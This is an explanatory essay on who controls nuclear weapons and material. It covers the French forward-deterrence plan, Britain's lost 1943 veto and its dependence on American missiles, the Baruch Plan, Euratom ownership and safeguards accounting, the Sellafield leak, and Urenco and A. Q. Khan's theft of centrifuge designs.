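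A week later, Meduza's *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the partners were planning deployments. The plan also includes new infrastructure, communications, and early-warning and intelligence links, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent*.

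Under the French scheme, partners get less control than NATO's hosts do. The warhead, the aircraft and the pilot are all French, so the host can only refuse the use of its airfield. RTL's *Dissuasion nucléaire avancée* (2026) stresses that the scheme creates no "European nuclear button", and Paris alone would decide on use. The scheme does avoid NATO's worst legal problem, because no non-nuclear state would receive a warhead even in war.

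France remains outside the Nuclear Planning Group, so a country such as Germany now deals with two separate nuclear planning systems. *The Archipelago and the Umbrella* (Stokes, 2026) warns that without careful coordination the two systems could send mixed signals and compete over bases. *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (Center for Security Studies, 2026) judges that the French offer can succeed only if NATO's nuclear protection continues, which makes it a poor substitute if the Americans leave.

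The arrangement also depends on French politics. Macron's term ends in 2027, and the next president could withdraw the aircraft and close the exercises to partners. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) treats the policy as a race to build something durable before French politics can undo it.

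## How did Britain move from a veto over the American bomb to reliance on American missiles?

France can set its own terms for forward deterrence because it builds its own weapons, while Britain gets its missiles from the United States. Yet at the start of the nuclear age, Britain had a written veto over any American use of the bomb, a power no ally has had since.

### The clause of 1943

British scientists had shown by 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but by 1943 the American project was far larger, and the Americans were telling the British less. Churchill pressed Roosevelt to restore the partnership, and they signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. It justifies pooling the work on "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb, on the grounds that building duplicate plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources in wartime.

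In the first clause, the two countries promised never to use the weapon against each other. In the second, they promised not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". They also agreed not to pass information to third parties unless both approved.

In return for these rights, Churchill disclaimed any post-war commercial interest beyond what the President considered fair, in a clause quoted in Arneson's State Department memo, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Each country could veto the other's use of the bomb, but in 1943 only the United States was likely to have one soon, so in practice the veto limited only the Americans.

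Britain had no physical means of enforcing the clause. No British personnel held keys to the weapons or guarded them. The veto would work only if American officials remembered it and chose to ask for Britain's consent.

### How Britain said yes

The Americans did ask for Britain's consent to use the bomb. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, the British military representative on the Combined Policy Committee, which supervised the joint work from Washington, told London that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill discussed how to give consent with Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, and initialled his approval on 1 July. Three days later Wilson told the committee at the Pentagon that Britain concurred. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record this in two sentences under the third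 agenda item.

The consent covered any use against Japan, so the Americans did not have to ask again before Nagasaki. Britain also sent a scientist and a military officer to the Pacific, where they watched the Nagasaki attack from an observation plane.

Historians disagree about how much the veto mattered. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) describes an "orthodox" view, held by the British official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, that the British knew their opinion hardly mattered and approved whatever the Americans wanted, partly in the hope of keeping the partnership going after the war. "Revisionist" historians think Churchill wanted the bomb used because it would increase British power, especially against the Soviet Union.

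Hymans objects that both accounts treat Britain as if its leaders all agreed. Anderson was deeply concerned about how the Americans would use the bomb. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, suggested on his own initiative to the American Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that Japan be given 48 hours' warning. Churchill discussed the subject with almost no one else and refused to brief the full Cabinet or the chiefs of staff. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima, later said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

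Britain could not have stopped an American crew from flying from an American base with an American bomb. But the Americans did get Britain's formal consent, and British officials could have asked at that point for a warning or for talks on post-war control, though Churchill did not. Because nobody tested the veto, his silence is only weak evidence that it had no force.

### Losing it

The veto rested on a secret promise between Roosevelt and Churchill. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, they signed a further note saying that collaboration should continue after the war until both governments agreed to end it. Roosevelt's copy was lost in his naval aide's files, and after his death American officials had to ask the British for theirs. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). It had already passed the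 Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped most cooperation with foreign governments.

President Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister had promised "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945, but the three governments did not agree on what this covered. Attlee wanted help with reactors that would make plutonium. Truman replied that he had meant basic science, and that nobody had told him the phrase covered designs for plants. American members of the Combined Policy Committee also pointed out that the United Nations Charter would require the governments to register a new agreement, and that publicity might damage the UN talks on international control.

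By late 1947 Britain held about 3,200 tons of uranium, far more than it was using, while the American bomb programme was running short. The two countries had split new ore equally since July 1946. In November 1947 the Under Secretary of State, Robert Lovett, discussed the matter with two senators. A memo of the conversation, published by the U.S. State Department, lists "scrapping" the consent clause among his aims. Lovett explained that the British had wanted the clause partly because they feared reprisals against Britain if the Americans used the bomb in Europe. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, warned that if the talks failed he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain.

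When the three-way talks opened in Washington in December, Lovett presented them as a fresh start. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947), he wanted the wartime agreements out of the way, except where they were still useful. He also wanted to record the result informally, perhaps in an agreed minute, and in January 1948 the committee did so. It called the minute a "modus vivendi", an interim arrangement that needed no Senate vote. (One of the joint secretaries who signed the December minutes was Donald Maclean, a British diplomat and Soviet agent, so Moscow may have known about the end of the veto before most of Congress did.)

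Britain gave up the consent clause and agreed to ship its surplus uranium to the United States, although its delegates had arrived with orders not to give up any. The United States also got all the uranium produced in the Belgian Congo, the main source, for two years. In return, Britain could receive information in nine agreed fields and keep enough ore for its current programme. The clause that let the President decide Britain's commercial rights lapsed with the rest of the Quebec Agreement.

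*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), a draft of Lovett's remarks to the congressional atomic committee, describes the exchange of information as "heavily loaded in our favor". Lovett was trying to persuade legislators who distrusted the deal, but Arneson's later memo also shows that the Americans did better than the British. They consistently got most of the ore and, citing the 1946 Act, shared less information than the British wanted.

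Britain gave up its veto shortly before American bombers on its soil gave it a new reason to want one. The B-29s began to arrive at British bases in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, although the first ones could not carry atomic bombs. In December 1950, after Truman seemed to suggest he might use the bomb in Korea, Attlee flew to Washington to recover some kind of commitment. He got only a statement that the President wished to keep him informed. Churchill, back in office, got more in January 1952, when he and Truman announced that using the American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a joint decision. This gave Britain a veto over the use of its own territory, much like the one other host countries have, whereas the 1943 clause had covered American bombs anywhere in the world.

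### Earning a way back

By the summer of 1948 the Americans had learned from Atomic Energy Commission staff, who had made an official visit, that Britain was making plutonium in a way that suggested it was aiming for weapons, according to committee records published by the State Department. The two governments negotiated again in 1949 about closer cooperation, but Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the Commission, dates the failure of the talks to 1950, when the physicist Klaus Fuchs, a former member of the British team at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

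Britain therefore built its bomb alone. It tested an atomic device off Australia in October 1952 and began testing hydrogen bomb designs in the Pacific in May 1957. The first results were disappointing, but a test on 8 November yielded about 1.8 megatons.

Sputnik had gone up the month before, and Eisenhower had already promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to relax the law. Britain immediately met the "substantial progress" test in the resulting amendment. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, one day after the amendment became law.

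The agreement lets the two countries exchange information about nuclear weapons and submarine reactors. A 1959 amendment added Article III bis, which covers the transfer of nuclear material and non-nuclear weapon parts. The agreement does not allow the transfer of complete weapons. Under it, the United States soon supplied the reactor for HMS Dreadnought, Britain's first nuclear-powered submarine, and Britain replaced its own hydrogen bomb design with a version of an American one.

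By building its own bomb, Britain had therefore gained what it could not get by appealing to wartime promises. That success also made it less inclined to develop its own designs, because American ones were cheaper and often better.

### Skybolt and Nassau

Britain planned to carry its warheads on its own missile, Blue Streak, but the government cancelled it as a military weapon in April 1960 because it was expensive and would have stood in fixed silos that a Soviet strike could destroy. The Thor missiles already in Britain were no substitute, since launching them required an American officer's key. Eisenhower had agreed to sell Britain a replacement, Skybolt, a ballistic missile that bombers would launch from the air. Around the same time, Macmillan let American missile submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland.

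Skybolt failed its first five test flights. The Pentagon had better missiles and decided in late 1962 to cancel it. That would have left Britain's bombers without a way to get past improving Soviet defences. American officials who disliked small national nuclear forces saw the cancellation as a chance to let the British one lapse.

Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas from 18 to 21 December. Kennedy offered to share the cost of finishing Skybolt, or to sell an older air-launched missile. Macmillan insisted on Polaris, which submarines could fire while submerged, and Kennedy agreed. A breach with Britain would have deprived Kennedy of a close ally and perhaps brought down a friendly government.

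Under the Nassau terms, the United States would sell the missiles, and Britain would build the submarines and supply its own warheads. Britain would assign the force to NATO and use it for the alliance's defence, except when the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. Britain did not have to justify that decision to Washington or NATO, or wait for their reply.

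The exception let Kennedy say that he had placed British weapons within the alliance, and let Macmillan tell Parliament that Britain had kept the final decision. Without it, Britain would have had trouble calling the force its own. President de Gaulle turned down a similar offer of Polaris, and in January 1963 he vetoed British entry to the European Economic Community, partly because he thought Britain too attached to the United States.

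The Polaris Sales Agreement of April 1963 formalised the deal. Britain paid the same price as the US Navy, plus 5 per cent towards development costs. Four submarines, each with 16 missiles, replaced the bombers as Britain's nuclear deterrent in the late 1960s.

The British government later tried to do more of the work itself. It spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a new front end for Polaris meant to get it through the missile defences around Moscow. Chevaline entered service only in 1982. By then Margaret Thatcher had chosen the American Trident to replace Polaris, and she soon switched to the newer D5 version so that Britain would operate the same missile as the US Navy. The first British Trident patrol began in December 1994.

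### Who can fire and who can supply

Britain has a strong claim to operational independence, the power to launch its nuclear weapons, or to refuse to launch them, without another government's help or permission. At Nassau, however, it chose to do without supply independence, the ability to build, maintain and replace those weapons on its own.

| Element | British part | American part |
|---|---|---|
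| Decision to fire | The Prime Minister alone | None |
| Submarines | Design and construction | Some technology, including for the next class |
| Missiles | A share of a common stock | Manufacture, and servicing at Kings Bay, Georgia |
| Warheads | Design and assembly | Re-entry body, some non-nuclear parts, access to test facilities |

In October 2024 Joe Pitt-Rashid, a Ministry of Defence director, told a House of Lords committee that the deterrent is "under complete political control of the British Prime Minister" (International Agreements Committee, *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024). Officials would say this whatever the facts, but the hardware supports the claim. British warheads have no American coded lock, and a submarine commander does not need an American message to fire. In the terms used for the dual-key cases, the United States has neither positive nor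 negative control at the moment of launch.

Washington's influence works more slowly. The United States could refuse to service missiles, sell spare parts or share data, and the British force would decline over time. Such a refusal could not stop an imminent launch, so it would be of little use to a president in a fast crisis. But it could matter a great deal to a British government planning ten years ahead, which might avoid quarrels with Washington even if no one made a threat.

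Dan Plesch, in the Foreign Policy Centre's *The Future of Britain's WMD*, concluded that the debate about replacing Trident rested on the "false premise" that Britain has an independent nuclear weapon. Britain does depend on the United States for supply, but his conclusion goes too far if it means that a prime minister could not fire without American approval.

### How long Britain could go on alone

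The Trident Commission, a cross-party inquiry organised by the disarmament think tank BASIC, gave the bleakest well-known estimate in 2014. It judged that if the United States withdrew all cooperation, Britain's nuclear capability would probably have a life expectancy of "months rather than years", as quoted in a news story archived by News Sniffer. BASIC's *UK’s nuclear deterrent entirely dependent on the US* highlighted the finding. The Commission also recommended keeping the deterrent, so its members had no obvious motive to exaggerate the weakness.

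Michael Quinlan, once the most senior civil servant in the Ministry of Defence, was less worried when he gave evidence to a Commons committee in 2006. He thought Britain could fire its missiles regardless of what Washington said, and would be in serious trouble only if the two countries became estranged over a very long period. The two views differ partly because Quinlan was considering a gradual falling-out, while the Commission was considering a complete and sudden break.

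The missiles aboard the submarines would still work immediately after a break with the United States. How long they lasted would depend mainly on how quickly missiles and parts became unusable without American servicing, a rate neither government publishes. Suppose Britain had 24 usable missiles and needed eight to arm the one boat it keeps on patrol. If a tenth of the remaining missiles failed each month, it would have eight left after about ten months, because 24 × 0.9¹⁰ is roughly 8. If a tenth failed each year, it would take about ten years. (This ignores the difficulty of moving missiles between boats.) People outside the programme who estimate months rather than years, or the reverse, are therefore largely guessing about maintenance, with little evidence to go on.

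The warheads would probably last longer than the missiles, since Britain builds them itself. But to replace the whole system on its own, Britain would have to develop a submarine-launched missile, which it has never done, though France has. After a break with the United States, Britain would probably have a force it could use at first but would trust less each year, with no replacement ready.

### An agreement without an expiry date

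The parts of the 1958 agreement that cover transfers of material and equipment used to expire unless the two governments renewed them, most recently every ten years. In July 2024 the governments signed an amendment that removed the expiry date, 31 December 2024, from Article III bis. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) reports that the amendment took effect on 14 November. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says the change makes the whole agreement enduring, and that cooperation has let Britain cut costs while keeping an operationally independent deterrent.

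Removing the date does not guarantee supply. The article on uranium still provides for transfers in such quantities, at such times and on such terms "as may be agreed", so the United States has promised a framework whose details remain open to negotiation. The missiles come under the Polaris Sales Agreement, which the amendment did not change.

Peers on the Lords committee worried that Parliament had lost its regular chance to examine the arrangement. Pitt-Rashid had called some of the changes "housekeeping", but he withdrew the word after Lord Boateng pressed him on whether it was appropriate for removing a scrutiny procedure. He also conceded that keeping the review clause would not have disadvantaged Britain much, though he did not expect Washington to react well.

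At the hearing, Pitt-Rashid said that more material and goods flow into Britain than out, and that the agreement has saved Britain a lot of money. He described the net effect as an American subsidy, though he could not put a figure on it. In return, he said, the Americans get a second group of expert scientists to check their thinking and the wider benefit of a nuclear-armed ally. *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship* (Kwong, 2026) similarly warns Washington not to underestimate what it receives.

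### American bombs on British jets

In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy at least 12 F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission. Britain had retired its last air-dropped nuclear bomb in 1998. The new aircraft would carry American B61-12 nuclear bombs, so RAF pilots would be in the same position as Belgian ones.

Guo (2026), in *英国持续推进核力量建设*, an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, expects the aircraft to be ready for the role in the mid-2030s and argues that they will tie Britain more closely to the United States. Beijing has an interest in portraying Britain as dependent, but the argument is correct about the bombs, which only an American president could release. The purchase would give Britain a smaller nuclear option without weakening the submarine force, over which the Prime Minister keeps full control. A prime minister who wanted to use a nuclear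 weapon without American approval would still have only Trident.

Britain's status as a nuclear-weapon state does not remove the legal difficulty with handing it bombs in wartime, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty also bans transfers to nuclear powers.

Bowen's 2026 paper for the think tank Policy Exchange, *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'*, argues for a second nuclear system under sovereign British control. Such a system would address the gap that the F-35A leaves, but Britain would have to design and maintain another weapon. Britain is already paying for a new warhead, Astraea, and *UK confirms new Astraea nuclear warhead progressing* (West, 2025) reports that the Ministry of Defence describes it as sovereign. According to Guo, though, Astraea will use the same re-entry body as the American W93 warhead, and British scientists rely on American sites for the subcritical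 experiments that check their designs without a nuclear explosion.

The submarines need replacing too. NTI's *United Kingdom Nuclear Overview* records a 2006 government estimate of £15 billion to £20 billion for four new boats. By the autumn of 2026 the government had approved another £8.4 billion for the next phase of the programme alone, with the first boat due in the early 2030s. Until then the older boats must keep up the patrols, and *Britain's Nuclear Question* (Watkins and Panda, 2026) discusses the problems their age is causing. For the next few years, British shipyards and maintenance crews may limit the deterrent more than anything Washington does.

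Some people would rather have Britain work with France than end its dependence on American missiles. Cameron (2026), in *How Feasible Is a European Nuclear Deterrent Without Washington?*, returned to his 2025 proposal that the two countries build a nuclear umbrella for Europe together. Their governments had taken a small step in that direction in July 2025, when the Northwood Declaration provided for a joint steering group to coordinate their forces. Each government kept the decision to fire its own weapons. Britain's half of a joint force would still depend on American missiles, unlike France's, and could deteriorate if Washington objected.

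Germany could also help pay for the British deterrent. RUSI's *British–German Nuclear Cooperation*, published in September 2026, argues that direct German funding would cause more problems than it solved, and prefers closer cooperation on conventional and nuclear deterrence together. If Germany paid for the submarines, it would have good reason to ask for a say in their use. Washington had tried to meet the same demand with the Multilateral Force.

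## Can an international body own and guard nuclear material?

The Multilateral Force would have made several governments joint owners of a set of missiles. In 1946 the United States had proposed a much broader arrangement, in which an international body would own or run every plant that could be used to make a bomb. Nobody created that body. But in 1957 six West European governments agreed that a common institution should own the fissile material in their civilian industries, and it still does.

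### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the State Department asked a group of advisers how an international agency might control atomic energy. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits mainly to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, expressed little faith in a treaty that outlawed the bomb and relied on inspectors to enforce it. Plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have had to detect cheating in legal factories. The advisers wanted the agency to do the dangerous work itself and leave other research and industry as free as possible.

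President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a version of this scheme to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and manage every plant producing fissile material in dangerous quantities. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives, and it would license less dangerous work. Baruch expected this to make inspection easier, because nobody else could lawfully run such a plant, so finding anyone else running one would be enough to raise the alarm.

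Ownership would not have stopped a government from seizing an Authority plant on its own soil. Baruch thought a country starting from nothing would need several years to make a bomb, and one that seized a plant might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He wanted plants and stockpiles spread around the world, which would have kept any one country from seizing most of them. At best, the other governments would have had about a year's warning, and their safety would have depended on how they responded.

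For this reason Baruch insisted on penalties with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto penalties. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko's proposal would first "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks. The American plan would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and give up its uranium while the Americans still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have had the Americans destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

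In December 1946 the UN commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks then produced no agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The Soviet delegation later complained, according to UN records, that the commission's task had been to prohibit the weapons as well as to control atomic energy.

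Some Americans who had worked on the original report blamed Baruch for adding the challenge to the veto. Dropping it would probably not have been enough to secure an agreement. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had already ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945. The American offer was also less firm than it sounded, since the treaty could override the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 only if the Senate approved it.

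### What Euratom owns

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) was a much smaller project among countries that already trusted one another more. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed its treaty in March 1957. They expected nuclear power to grow quickly and uranium to be scarce, and they wanted to share the supply fairly. The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) still contains the main provisions, which the European Commission now administers.

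Article 86 makes "special fissile materials" the property of the Community. The term covers plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, but not natural uranium, which can belong to anyone. But Article 87 leaves most of the rights of ownership with the holder. Anyone who has properly come into possession of the material has an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the treaty's rules on safeguards, supply and health.

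Article 52 set up a Supply Agency with an option to buy any ore, natural uranium or fissile material that producers in the member states offer, and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, whether the material comes from inside or outside the Community. The Agency may not favour one user over another. If it can't fill every order, Article 60 requires it to divide the available supply in proportion to the orders. Under Article 66, if the Agency cannot deliver in reasonable time, or can do so only at excessive prices, the Commission can let users buy directly from abroad for a year.

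The feared shortage never came, and the Agency never became the central trader that the treaty describes. Utilities negotiate with suppliers themselves and send the contract to the Agency, whose signature makes it valid. Chronicle.lu reports that the Agency handled 259 transactions in 2024, 17 per cent more than the year before, on a budget of €270,000. (The Commission pays its staff separately.)

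The signature still gives the Agency some power. In the 1990s it refused to let a German utility buy cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union on the terms the utility wanted, because it was trying to limit Europe's dependence on that source. The Court of Justice upheld the Agency's decision in 1999. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) recorded that utilities had made significant progress in moving away from Russian supplies.

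### One shipment of fuel

Suppose a Swedish utility pays an American supplier €60 million for 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, roughly a year's fuel for a large reactor. The Agency signs the contract. The utility must notify the Commission at least five working days before anyone unpacks the material.

Once the uranium is in Sweden, it belongs to the Community. The Community does not pay for it, however, because Article 89 requires two entries in a special account, and they cancel out:

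| Entry | Community | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| The uranium becomes Community property | −€60 million | +€60 million |
| The Community leaves it with the utility | +€60 million | −€60 million |
| Balance | 0 | 0 |

If the price of uranium then falls by a fifth, the utility bears the €12 million loss, because Article 89 assigns every gain and loss to the holder. The utility also stores the fuel, burns it and pays for managing the spent fuel. The plutonium that forms in the reactor automatically becomes Community property too.

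The utility has less freedom if it wants to sell. Fissile material produced in the Community can leave it only through the Agency, with the Commission's authorisation. The Commission can also take the material away if the utility breaks the safeguards rules. Ownership makes that a little simpler in law, since the Commission would be recovering its own property, but any government can pass a law allowing confiscation. Under the European Union text, even the utility's customers elsewhere would notice little difference, because the holder has the rights that matter in business.

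Britain's departure from Euratom's system at the end of 2020 showed that Euratom's legal ownership of nuclear material had little practical effect. Euratom gave up its title to the fissile material in Britain, including one of the world's largest stocks of civilian plutonium, and the title passed to the holders, but the material stayed where it was.

Community ownership has two large exceptions. When a foreign customer sends uranium to Europe for enrichment and takes it back, Article 75 leaves the title with the customer. Military material is also excluded, because Article 86 covers only material that is subject to safeguards, and Article 84 exempts material that a state is processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment. France could therefore take material out of the common system by assigning it to its weapons programme. Euratom's inspectors check that users are doing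 what they have declared, and a declared military use does not break the treaty. The ban on nuclear weapons for the other members comes from the NPT and their own commitments.

### How inspectors look for missing material

The Community owns the material but has custody of very little of it. It monitors what others hold through safeguards, which are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections used to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material. The current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which took effect in July 2025.

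The operator of a new plant first describes its design, submitting a full declaration at least 200 days before any nuclear material arrives. Inspectors use the description to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones where they can measure everything that enters or leaves. The operator then reports every change in each area monthly, in grams. The operator must also stop and measure the material actually present at least once every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between measurements.

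The comparison gives the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory.

If an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg, the books show 520 kg. If the measured total is 518 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in pipes, or the measurements may be wrong.

In a large plant, measurement error can exceed the amount of material needed for a bomb. Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 0.3 per cent, or 24 kg. An inspector who accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants a 95 per cent chance of catching a theft can reliably detect only losses of about 79 kg (3.3 standard deviations) or more. The International Atomic Energy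 Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb. So a thief could in principle take several bombs' worth without it showing up in the yearly accounts. Oppenheimer's group had worried about this sort of plant in 1946. Euratom responds by measuring more often and by watching the material as well as counting it.

The attention that material gets under the rules depends on its quantity in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so the 20 tonnes in the Swedish example come to 20,000 × 0.045², or 40.5 effective kilograms. At 90 per cent enrichment, 50 kg would count for the same. Each kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram.

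Seals and cameras monitor the material between inspections. Inspectors in Luxembourg review the footage. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes software, trained by the inspectors, that cut the number of events needing manual review over six months from 700 to 11. The operator must file a special report without delay if material appears to be missing or a container has changed so that someone could remove material.

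Euratom's inspectors have unusually strong rights of entry. Article 81 gives them access at all times to all relevant places, records and people. The host government can send an escort, who must not delay them. If a plant refuses, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. In an emergency the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

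### Who checks what

After the NPT, Euratom's non-nuclear members also had to accept IAEA safeguards, and their governments did not want two sets of inspectors doing the same job. The two organisations signed an agreement that came into force in 1977. European Commission (1979) describes "lengthy and difficult discussions" over how to apply it, which produced compromises such as joint inspection teams. Operators report to the Commission, which can pass the data to the IAEA, and the IAEA verifies the results for itself. Since 2004 an additional protocol has required wider declarations about nuclear sites, which help the IAEA look for unreported activities.

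France accepts IAEA inspections under a separate agreement, but the European Commission carries out by far the most inspections there, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Inspections*. Euratom treats civilian plutonium in France much as it does in Germany, whereas the IAEA concentrates on countries that have promised not to make weapons.

The Commission's workload grew from about 140 installations in the 1960s, not counting mines, to around 700, plus more than 1,500 small holders of nuclear material, and it checked some 9,000 accounting declarations a year. The IAEA made more than 3,000 verification visits to over 1,300 sites worldwide in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Britain now has its own safeguards regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, whose *Safeguards annual report 2025* (2025) records 31 IAEA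 inspections at four British facilities.

### The leak at Sellafield

Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty lists four penalties for companies that break the rules: a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under an outside administrator, and the withdrawal of nuclear material. The Commission has rarely gone beyond a warning, but in 1990 it put a West German fuel plant at Lingen under administration after uranium left for the United States in containers that were supposed to be empty.

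A leak at Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England, shows the uses and limits of nuclear material accounting. In April 2005 workers at its Thorp reprocessing plant found that a broken pipe had spilled about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell. The liquid held roughly 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, enough for 20 bombs by the IAEA's measure. The cell contained the spill and nobody had stolen anything, but the pipe had leaked for months while plant staff missed several signs, including a gap in the accounts.

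After inspecting the site, the Commission formally warned in February 2006 that Sellafield's accounting and reporting fell short of Euratom's standards, though it found no evidence of diversion. A British court fined the operator £500,000 that October for breaching its safety licence. The accounts helped reveal the leak, but too late to have prevented a theft.

The Commission's warning took effect without a vote by any government, as Baruch had wanted in 1946. But its sanctions apply to companies, and a company can't go to war or build a bomb against its own state's will. The IAEA deals with states, and it can only report a serious breach to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response.

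### Urenco's unanimous committee

Euratom's members share ownership of material and leave most of the technology in national or private hands. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany went further by forming a joint company around the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. All three had been developing centrifuges, but none had a secure market on its own. They also wanted to stop relying on American enriched uranium. Bonn had another reason to favour a joint company, which made a West German enrichment industry less alarming to the country's neighbours.

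Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, and the uranium enrichment company Urenco followed. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco through state companies, and German utilities own the other third. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the company. It decides unanimously on matters such as technology exports, security rules and safeguards, so each government has a veto. The treaty also forbids the company to make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear explosives.

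The veto caused friction early on. In the late 1970s, Dutch politicians delayed a contract to supply enriched uranium to Brazil, which had not joined the NPT, while they demanded tighter guarantees. Britain and West Germany wanted to go ahead. West Germany also planned an enrichment plant at Gronau, near the Dutch border, which opened in 1985 and made the country less dependent on Dutch decisions.

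Unanimity has also made it hard for owners to leave Urenco. In 2013 the British government announced that it wanted to sell its one-third stake, and the Dutch government was prepared to sell too. The governments first had to agree on how to protect the technology under a new owner, and the sale never took place.

### What Khan took

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. He soon visited the centrifuge plant at Almelo, although his security clearance did not cover this. In the autumn of 1974 he spent more than two weeks there helping translate German documents on the most advanced centrifuge designs.

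India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his help. A colleague at FDO, the photographer Frits Veerman, grew suspicious and told his superiors. Dutch security officials were watching Khan by 1975 but did not arrest him. He left for Pakistan that December, knowing the designs and which firms supplied the parts.

The supplier list may have mattered almost as much as the drawings. A centrifuge needs special steel, precision bearings and electronics that run reliably at very high speed, and Khan knew which European companies would sell them. Pakistan produced highly enriched uranium within a decade and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

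A Dutch court convicted A. Q. Khan in his absence in 1983 of attempting to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly. Urenco's Joint Committee could have refused an export of centrifuge designs to Pakistan, but it never received a request for one. Britain and West Germany had relied on vetting at a Dutch subcontractor to protect their own secrets.

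### Machines the customer may not open

Urenco and its partners later adopted a more restrictive way of supplying centrifuges, often called the "black box" model, in which a plant's operator may not open or study the centrifuges it runs. This rule applies at the French plant at Tricastin and at Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which the United States licenses and inspects. Enrichment Technology Company makes the centrifuges for both Urenco and the French company Areva, which became its equal owners in 2006. Before that, France had to join the three original governments in a new treaty.

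The supplier's staff build and install the centrifuges. Each rotor spins in a vacuum inside a closed casing and can run for decades without maintenance. When a centrifuge fails, the operator usually shuts it off and leaves it in place. The customer controls the flow of uranium gas, the power supply and the product, but has no routine reason to look inside the machines. The supplier keeps the knowledge of the technology while the customer uses it, a division similar to the one at the Belgian air base that holds B61 bombs, except that the customer doesn't need daily permission to run the plant.

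The centrifuge has nothing like a permissive action link. A government that seized the plant could cut a centrifuge open, though it would lose the supplier's help. Copying it would still require the materials and manufacturing skill that Khan spent years buying. Russia has sold complete centrifuge plants to China since the 1990s, and China now also makes its own centrifuges. Outsiders do not know how much its engineers learned from the Russian ones.

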